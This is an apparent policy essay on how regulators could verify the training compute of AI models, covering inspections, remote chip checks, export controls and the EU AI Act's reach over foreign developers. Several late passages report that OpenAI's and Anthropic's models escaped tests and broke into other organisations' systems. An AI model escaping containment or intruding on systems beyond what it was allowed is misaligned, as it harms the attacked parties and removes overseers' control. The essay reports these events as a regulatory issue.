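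Legal protection for whistleblowers helps employees in the EU or California, but it does little for an engineer whose own government ordered the secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews as another way to get information from such people. Interviewers could look for contradictions between accounts, although staff may be able to lie without being caught. Lie-detection technology might one day help, but governments could also abuse it.

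Intelligence agencies can gather information without permission, so a state can use them to investigate a rival that refuses to cooperate. But their evidence is hard for third parties to check, since publishing it may expose the source. A government could be quite sure that a rival had a hidden data centre and still be unable to convince anyone else.

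## Is on-site inspection necessary?

Satellite images, electricity records and insiders can make a regulator suspicious of a site, but confirming the suspicion may require an on-site inspection. In an on-site inspection, officials or experts acting for them visit the place where the chips are and have the right to examine the equipment and records there.

The EU, California and New York do not provide for on-site inspections to check a model's training compute, but most proposed international agreements do. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that another state finds suspicious.

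Several other checks resemble an inspection but differ in who sees the chips:

| Check | Who sees the chips | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Officials or their experts | Which chips are there, how they are connected, what the records on site contain |
| Accredited auditor's visit | A private firm that the regulator has approved | The same, if the auditor is competent and independent |
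| Live video tour | The company's own staff, who carry the camera | Whatever the staff show |
| Permanent monitoring equipment | Nobody, after installation | Continuous images or readings from the places that have the equipment |
| Remote test of a model | Nobody | What the finished model can do |

Avellar and Grunewald treat visits by officials and by accredited auditors as the same method. Using auditors means the regulator needs fewer staff, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the data centre pays it and can hire a different one next year. The United States does not yet have an accreditation system for auditors of chip exports.

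### What inspectors would do

Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspections under US export controls could check whether exported chips are still where they should be. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. During the visit, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. The inspectors then report any discrepancies and recommend what to do about them.

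At one chip a minute, checking 100,000 serial numbers would take nearly 1,700 hours, so inspectors can save time by sampling. If 5% of the chips in the inventory were missing, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to pick racks at random and look up the chips' serial numbers in the inventory. This second test is more important for a compute threshold, since a developer gains little by declaring chips it doesn't have.

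Inspectors can also be deceived. According to Fortune (2026), US prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case allege that the defendants fooled a Commerce Department audit after the real servers had gone to China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant has pleaded guilty and that the company's co-founder denies the charges.

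Inspectors should therefore confirm that the chips are running and check the labels for signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its built-in secret key, which an empty replica could not do.

For a compute threshold, inspectors would also need to know what training runs the chips could carry out together and what they had been used for. They would examine the network links, because 16,000 chips on one fast network could carry out a run that 2,000 separate eight-chip servers could not. Cables leading to another building would be a reason to inspect that building too. Inspectors would interview the engineers who schedule training runs, preferably one at a time so that they could compare the answers. They would copy the job logs directly from the machines that store them, before anyone could edit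 the files.

Without the logs, an inspector sees only what is there on the day of the visit. A cluster of 16,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, so an inspector who came once a year and looked only at the chips could not tell whether the cluster had completed one such run or twenty. Ansari notes that inspection also takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### The argument that visits are necessary

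The case for inspections has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can falsify its own records.
2. For some computing, nobody else has records that would expose the falsehood.
3. Only somebody at the site can establish which chips are there and how they are connected.
4. A regulator that wants to be confident in a declaration therefore has to make some visits.

Tax authorities visit very few taxpayers, although taxpayers can falsify records just as developers can. The authorities rely mainly on reports from third parties. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport only about 1% of wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from. For income that hardly anyone else reports, such as a small trader's cash sales, the figure is about 55%.

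If a developer rents all its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of the chip-hours, so the developer could not safely understate them without the provider's help. It would also have to trust everyone who worked on the training run not to report it, and governments can make that less likely by offering rewards. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would pay people who report export-control violations 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If the EU paid similar rewards, an insider whose evidence led to a €300 million fine would receive at least €30 million.

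Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, but everyone who files one knows that an audit is possible. Their experience supports making on-site inspections rare, though it doesn't show that a compute regulator could do without the power to carry them out.

A more serious problem is that when a developer has its own data centres, nobody else has detailed records of what its chips did.

Even so, seeing the chips may not help much. The developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP had rented 16,000 H100s for 60 days. Inspectors who visited the data centre six months later would find 16,000 H100s, as the invoices indicated, but they would need the job logs to learn how the 17 million unexplained chip-hours were used.

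In a dispute like this, the main advantage of a visit over a written request is that officials, rather than the developer, choose which files to copy. The logs may be easier to reach from the developer's offices than from the data centre, which may be in another country. Searching the offices could therefore be more useful than inspecting the chips, although it would still depend on the developer not having falsified the logs when it made them.

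### Checking chips from a distance

The claim that only somebody at the site can establish which chips are there is the easiest of the three premises to test, because there are several ways to check a chip remotely. Avellar and Grunewald rated the main ones for export controls:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Use so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established | High, mainly for staff |
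| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Similar systems exist | Lower than a visit |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Similar systems exist | Lower than a visit |
| Short-notice chip returns | High | Relatively invasive | New | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff |
| Delay-based location checks | High | Not invasive | New | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |

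A "high" rating means a method would be hard to evade even for a well-funded group with links to a state. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results. They also concern where exported chips are, which is only part of what a regulator needs to know about training compute.

#### Video

In a video tour, the auditor tells staff where to point the camera, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The main danger is that the company could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. To make this harder, the auditor can make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code the auditor has just read out. Fixed cameras can carry a built-in digital certificate that identifies the device, and each camera can be positioned to record tampering with another.

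Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Some nuclear sites could add laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded object. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the same for chips, because a cheater would then have to fake both the camera images and the laser readings. But cameras cover only the rooms where they are installed, and staff leading a tour can avoid a room that the auditor doesn't know about.

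#### Chip returns

A regulator with a register of chips could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips in. Avellar and Grunewald propose a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for delivering them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner that had smuggled its chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time. If 10% of the chips were missing, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

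The researchers expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need around 450 replacements a year, so another 29 returns would hardly be noticeable. A fleet of 10,000 would need only about 45, so 29 returns would increase the number of chips to swap by almost two-thirds. The regulator could lend owners spare chips in the meantime.

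Chip returns would be less useful for a compute threshold, because a developer with a secret site in the same country could fetch the chip from there and deliver it on time. The method also cannot reveal chips missing from the register.

#### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, so another chip cannot reply in its place. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

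A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the owner can send the traffic by a longer route to hide the chip's location. Owners could also use faster private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. The check works only when the chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit or storage. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

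The running costs are small for the industry. Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is the price of only about 420 H100s at $30,000 each. But the check gives only a rough location. The area within 500 kilometres of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and hundreds of buildings that could hold a data centre, so the check could show that a chip had not reached China but not which building it was in.

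Remote methods can often confirm that a known chip is roughly where its owner says it is. They are poor at finding unregistered chips and reveal little about how chips are connected, so on-site inspection is largely necessary for those two purposes.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of remote checking. As first drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. An August 2025 redraft, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

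The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The latest version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so some companies might be able to comply without location checks on the chips themselves.

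The original bill, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Chip returns and location checks both need such a register. Within a year, the department would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what the chips are doing. That study might help with compute thresholds, but the location requirement would not measure training compute and would apply only to chips sent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

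Without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips and can verify their location and identity. Nvidia will also continue to check products at customers' sites, which suggests that it does not regard the software as a full substitute for visits. The company has reportedly sent field inspectors to establish whether customers are genuine businesses (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

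Inspectors from a seller such as Nvidia may know the equipment better than a regulator's would. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking, so a regulator should have access to the underlying results, not just Nvidia's assurance that nothing was wrong.

### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Even careful inspectors can miss buildings that a state has not declared. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were already visiting. The extent of the programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

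Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's heavy reliance on routine visits to particular facilities. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each state and to adjust its inspections accordingly. Similarly, a perfect inventory of one data hall does not rule out another hall next door. Inspectors therefore need permission to follow up leads from satellite images, trade records and informants.

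Inspectors checking for AI chips would also lack one of the IAEA's best tools. Nuclear inspectors take samples from surfaces and the surroundings, which can contain traces of uranium or plutonium long after the material is gone. AI chips leave no comparable residue. A building without chips might still have a suspicious amount of cooling and electrical equipment, but that would not show what ran there.

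The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tries to address undeclared sites through challenge inspections. A member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours of receiving the request.

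The rules also protect secrets through "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms and switch off computer systems. These limits may be tolerable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but switching off the computers in an AI data centre would remove most of the evidence. A treaty on AI would therefore need different rules. It could, for example, let inspectors compare hashes of the logs on site without taking the logs away.

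Timing would be another difficulty. Under the convention, a state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which gives it five days in all. A site with 10,000 H100s would contain about 1,250 eight-chip servers, weighing some 160 tonnes in total. A determined government could probably remove many of them in that time, though not the cooling plant, and it could delete the logs in minutes. Inspectors who had received hashes of the logs during the year could at least tell that logs were missing.

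No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its record does not show how well such inspections work. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused state would demand one in return. The possibility of a challenge may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Intrusion, security and cost

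An inspector who can examine servers and network equipment could also learn how a company builds its clusters, or attach a device that steals data. Photographs of the power supply and cooling would help a saboteur. In a cloud data centre, a visit could expose customers unrelated to the investigation. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power among those who run it.

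A company can reduce the risks of an inspection by escorting inspectors, keeping their equipment off its network, and letting them take out only counts, serial numbers and hashes. Data centres already admit outside auditors to obtain security certificates, so a short escorted visit would not be extraordinary. Copying job logs is more intrusive, so a regulator should have to explain why it needs them. Officials from a rival state would be a much greater security risk than domestic ones, whatever rules they promised to follow.

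On-site inspections mainly require staff time. Suppose a team of five spends two weeks on each visit, including preparation and the report. Each visit would then take 50 working days, and thirty visits a year would take 1,500, or about seven full-time staff. The EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect, so the visits would occupy more than a sixth of them. An office of that size could manage a handful of visits a year, but routine visits to every large site would take staff away from checks that probably reveal more.

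Stricter inspections would cost much more. Ansari describes an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level combines short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and tests that destroy sample chips. Brundage and colleagues do not think audits at this level are technically or organisationally feasible yet.

### Who needs a visit

A regulator does not need to inspect a cooperative domestic developer. The developer's accounts and its cloud provider's bills can support the compute figure it declares. Most remaining disagreements will be about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, and inspecting chips cannot settle them. If the developer owns its data centres, an accredited auditor could visit once to confirm the number of chips and how they are connected. After that, purchase records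 and an occasional video tour should be enough to keep the inventory up to date.

A regulator dealing with a reluctant developer needs the power to inspect but should rarely have to use it. Good reasons for a visit would include invoices that the developer cannot explain, or an engineer's report that part of a training run is missing from the declaration. The visit should be unannounced, so that the developer cannot prepare the logs beforehand, and should cover the offices as well as the data centre. The European Commission has no such power over models, because its new right to enter premises concerns AI systems.

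Between rival states, inspections are necessary but not sufficient. A government can falsify the records that a regulator would normally cross-check, and punish whistleblowers. Other states have no ordinary way to fine it. Some of the technical alternatives also require access to the site, because somebody has to install network taps and confirm that no cable bypasses them. Inspections and these alternatives both depend on each state agreeing to admit foreign inspectors.

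Visits to the large known sites would be worthwhile even if a state also had secret ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a state with small secret data centres might use them for forbidden research but would still prefer to train its models on large monitored clusters, where most of the computing power is. Inspectors could make that training difficult, but they could not stop the state from doing all the work more slowly at its secret sites.

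To look for those sites, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that they might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had converted one into a data centre. That is conceivable because smelters are few and large, but checking every possible site would be hopeless at the lowest thresholds under discussion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a proposal to regulate training above 10^21 FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s could reach in less than four days.

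## Developers outside the regulator's territory

An EU official has no right to enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou, even if EU law applies to the model a company is training there. Under international law, a state can often make rules for people and events abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe), but it needs the host state's consent to enforce those rules there through searches, seizures or arrests (jurisdiction to enforce).

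The standard source on how far a state's jurisdiction extends is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule that stopped Turkey from applying its criminal law to an event outside its territory. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it, so if the officer had stayed in France, Turkey could not have sent police there to arrest him.

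Lawyers still argue about how closely conduct abroad must be linked to a state before that state can regulate it. Sales into the state's market are one of the safer legal bases for doing so. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that European competition law covers foreign companies that agree on prices abroad and then charge those prices to European customers.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

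The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer and its chips are located. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through an API, as a download, in a chatbot or phone app, or as a copy on a customer's own machines.

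Under Article 54, a foreign developer must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release, gives the AI Office information on request and cooperates with its investigations. Some states object when a foreign authority sends binding demands directly to companies on their territory, and the office can avoid this legal difficulty by writing to the representative instead of the developer.

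The sanctions also take effect inside the EU. National courts enforce the Commission's fines, so they can collect from a developer's bank account in Dublin or from money that German customers owe it. If a developer has no assets in the EU, the Commission would need help from a foreign court, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' penalties. The Commission could still restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. If the developer sells access online, an official can check remotely whether it has complied.

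### What the representative knows

A representative may be the developer's own subsidiary or a specialised firm such as Mätzler's, and either may know only what the developer has told it. Article 54 requires the developer to empower its representative to verify that the documentation exists and that the developer has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55. These checks do not cover the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. A representative could therefore do all the checks the Act mentions without asking whether a declared total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is right.

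If the AI Office asked for job logs, the representative would probably have to forward the request to the developer, because the technical documentation covers the total compute and training time but not the logs. The developer would then choose what to send. The developer also does not need to appoint a representative until just before it puts the model on the market, even though it may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

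The Act gives representatives little reason to investigate. Article 101 allows fines against developers but not against their representatives. A representative that has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. That could be a valuable warning, but a representative that never looks at the logs will rarely have grounds to resign, and resigning would lose it a client.

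In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One inexpensive step would be to require representatives to keep invoices, chip-hour records and hashes of the training logs. A developer could still falsify these, but it would have to do so before knowing what the AI Office would ask.

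### An American company selling access online

Among developers outside its territory, the EU can most easily regulate those that serve European customers. A developer places its model on the EU market as soon as it offers access to customers there, even if the model never leaves a server in Virginia. The developer needs a representative in the EU, has European revenue it could lose, and usually has an office in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Dublin.

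The developer could avoid the Act by not serving Europe. If it refused European addresses and payment cards, but a few Europeans still gained access by disguising their location, it could reasonably argue that it had not supplied the model in the EU.

### A Chinese company releasing free weights

When a developer uploads a model's weights to a public repository, the developer rather than the repository's operator is the model's provider under the EU AI Act. If the licence is free and open-source and the model is not in the systemic-risk category, the developer does not have to appoint an EU representative or keep technical documentation. The AI Office may then have no contact in the EU and no technical documentation to request. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

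The European Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Developers that use such licences have to appoint a representative whatever the model's size, even if people call the model "open".

Developers sometimes publish enough for an outsider to check a model's total training compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024), the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also gives 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The two figures are consistent if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, but both rely on DeepSeek's own reporting.

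The check is harder when the developer discloses less. Published weights reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, so a developer that understated its token count could appear to be below the threshold.

The Commission could also tell the developer to stop offering the model in the EU, but this would achieve little because copies already on European computers would keep working. The developer would lose no revenue from a free download, although it might worry about its paid services.

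In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Apple and Google have European operations to protect, so their app stores can give a regulator some influence over a developer that has none, but removing an app does not give the regulator any records of training compute.

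### A developer that excludes the EU

A model can reach the EU market inside another company's product even if its developer doesn't offer it there. Suppose a Californian developer licenses a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. Under section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's guidelines, the model counts as placed on the EU market once the app goes on sale in Spain. The Californian developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use in products meant for the EU. If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider.

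The exact wording of a licence matters. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model probably meets the Commission's test, because it does not apply in the EU and forbids using the model or its output there. Meta's terms for Llama 4 probably do not meet the test. They deny rights in its multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) to people living in the EU and companies based there, but make an exception for people who use a product containing the model. The Brazilian company could therefore build Llama 4 into its app and sell the app in Spain without breaking that restriction.

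If the exclusion is valid, the Brazilian company has to document a model that somebody else trained and, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, report a compute figure that it may never have seen. The guidelines offer a fallback for companies that modify a model without knowing its original compute, but not for companies that only build one into a product. The Californian developer would have no duty under the Act to help. The Commission could take the app off the market and still not learn how much compute went into the model.

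A court may also reject the Commission's reading. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Brazilian company neither developed the model nor commissioned it. If the Court of Justice agreed with the company, Europeans could be using a model that had no provider under the Act.

### A model used only inside the company

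California's SB 53 covers a developer once it has trained a model above 10^26 operations or begun to do so. The EU's duties depend on market access, so the two laws can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a large Californian company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP:

| What the company does with the model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to European customers | Covered | Covered |
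| Sells access only in the United States | Not covered | Covered |
| Uses it internally for work essential to a service that it sells in Europe | Covered, on the Commission's reading | Covered |
| Uses it internally, only for research | Disputed | Covered |
| Finishes training and never uses it | Probably not covered | Covered |

According to the European Commission, a developer can place a model on the market just by using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This could cover the large "parent" model that a company uses to train a smaller one for sale. The parent's training compute does not count towards the smaller model's total, but the Commission could argue that the parent is on the market too because the company could not have made its product without it. The developer would reply that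 it had used the parent only in development. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion became an urgent issue in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from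 the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the AI Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

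Regnier's version would not help much with compute. A model that escapes and attacks a European company has an obvious effect on the EU, but training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas and keeping it there does not. The Commission would need its broader argument about the whole life of a model, which is strongest when the developer already plans to sell in Europe. If a company trained a model for research and decided a year later to sell it in the EU, it would be unclear whether the two-week notification period began before training, when the company knew how large the run would be, or only when it decided to sell.

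A rule triggered by training covers more models than one triggered by sale, but the additional models are harder to find. Once a company sells a model, regulators can test it and compare it with competing models. Only the company and, in part, its cloud provider may know about an unreleased model. California's rule also requires some connection to California, and a German developer that trained in Norway and sold nothing in the United States might not have one. The EU's rule would cover that developer as soon as it sold to Europeans.

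### Chips in a third country

A developer in the United States might train a model on chips in Malaysia that belong to a company in Singapore, and sell access to it in the EU. The developer would have the same duties under the AI Act as if it had trained the model in France, but the evidence would be in three countries. The developer would have the job logs, the Singaporean company the bills, and the Malaysian electricity supplier the meter readings. Article 91 lets the Commission demand records only from the developer.

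Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar problem for US export controls. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical unless the governments cooperate formally, because investigators would need the company's records and perhaps on-site inspections. However, US export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country, so a foreign reseller can break American law without ever doing business in America. US officials can fine that reseller without another government's help, but they need extradition to put it on trial. The EU has no comparable rule tying its compute threshold to the chips.

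The EU could solve part of the problem by requiring developers that sell in Europe to include a clause in their cloud contracts letting the cloud company confirm chip-hours directly to the AI Office. The Singaporean company would then send its bills with its customer's consent, and no European official would have to exercise any power in Singapore. This would require new legislation, and it would fail where local law forbids the cloud company to share the information.

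### Laws that forbid disclosure

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data broadly enough to include a job log or an invoice. It does not define a law enforcement body, but an office that can have a company fined probably qualifies. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000) and revoke its business licence.

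A Chinese developer that received a request from the AI Office could therefore need Beijing's permission to answer. The EU's maximum fine is much higher than China's, but few companies would risk their licence at home to avoid a fine abroad. Article 91 makes no exception for developers that foreign law forbids to reply. In a similar conflict, the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law against sending evidence abroad did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. A European court might rule the same way, but the developer would still have to break either EU or Chinese law.

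Article 36 leaves some gaps. It concerns data stored in China, so it may not cover logs from chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia. A developer could also publish its chip-hours and token counts in a technical report before any authority asks for them, as DeepSeek did for V3.

Other countries have narrower restrictions. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. An auditor who collected evidence for the AI Office in a Zurich data centre without that permission could commit a crime, even if invited by the owner. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to foreign governments. Its ban on giving governments customer records, such as bills, applies to American governments but not to foreign ones,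 so a cloud company could voluntarily give the AI Office a customer's bills unless its contract said otherwise.

### American pressure on the EU

The US government can also stop its companies from cooperating. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably identify users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

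The order interfered with European testing. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version while ENISA was shut out. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1.

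The United Kingdom also had trouble getting access to foreign developers' models. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

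These disputes were about access to models, and ENISA was not using the AI Office's legal powers. But if the office demanded access under Article 92 while a similar US order was in force, the developer would have to choose between an EU fine and American penalties that can include prison. It would almost certainly obey the US order. Compute records are less likely to cause such a conflict, because a foreign government would learn very little from a total such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But Hoefer notes that US export rules also cover non-public technical data. The Commerce Department could try to apply them to detailed training logs.

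The broader threat is US retaliation, which so far has mostly concerned EU laws other than the AI Act. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. That month, the US Trade Representative named the French AI developer Mistral among European companies that could face restrictions in response to those rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced in July 2026 an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets.

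The AI Act may soon face its first serious test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The cases concern the break-ins rather than compute, but they could help settle whether the Commission can enforce the Act over what a developer does with a model before release, and therefore whether it can ask how much compute went into an unreleased model.

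### How developers have responded

Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has not signed any of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Model Documentation Form, which has a field for training compute, is in the transparency chapter. xAI, whose Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, has therefore not promised to fill in the form, although the AI Act still requires it to document the model.

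Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first requests on safety, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office was still analysing those answers when it sent both companies more questions, because developers' mandatory incident reports had not given it an overall picture of how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had earlier volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

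According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission is less likely to learn from the news that a developer has understated its compute total, because there is no victim who might notice and complain, as there is when another company is attacked.

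Other developers stayed out of the informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, they included those that received the copyright requests in August. It is unclear how many of them were foreign.

### Is access to the market enough?

A company with many European customers should usually have enough financial reason to comply. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €300 million, but leaving the EU would cost it €2 billion in revenue every year. Keeping invoices and answering letters would cost a tiny fraction of either sum.

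The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's ability to shape companies' behaviour worldwide the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a company cannot easily make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Training is a good example. A developer can delay a model's European release or change its features there, but the model has only one training history, so a truthful declaration to the AI Office describes the same run that produced the American version.

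The threat of losing market access has even overcome Chinese secrecy rules. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the refusals continued. About 200 companies could have lost their American listings, so Beijing had a strong reason to compromise. It gave way in 2022, and the inspectors examined the auditors' files in Hong Kong. The EU would need to make a similarly large threat to get the same result, and Chinese AI developers may not earn enough in Europe for it to do so.

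The threat of losing European sales does not work against developers who do not need them. A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use has no European sales to lose. The same is true of a company that releases its model weights for free and earns its money in China, or one that uses its best models only for its own research. The maximum fine for a developer with little or no turnover is €15 million, and the Commission may never collect it if the developer has no assets in Europe.

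France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition software, €20 million in 2022 for collecting Europeans' photographs without permission, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable.

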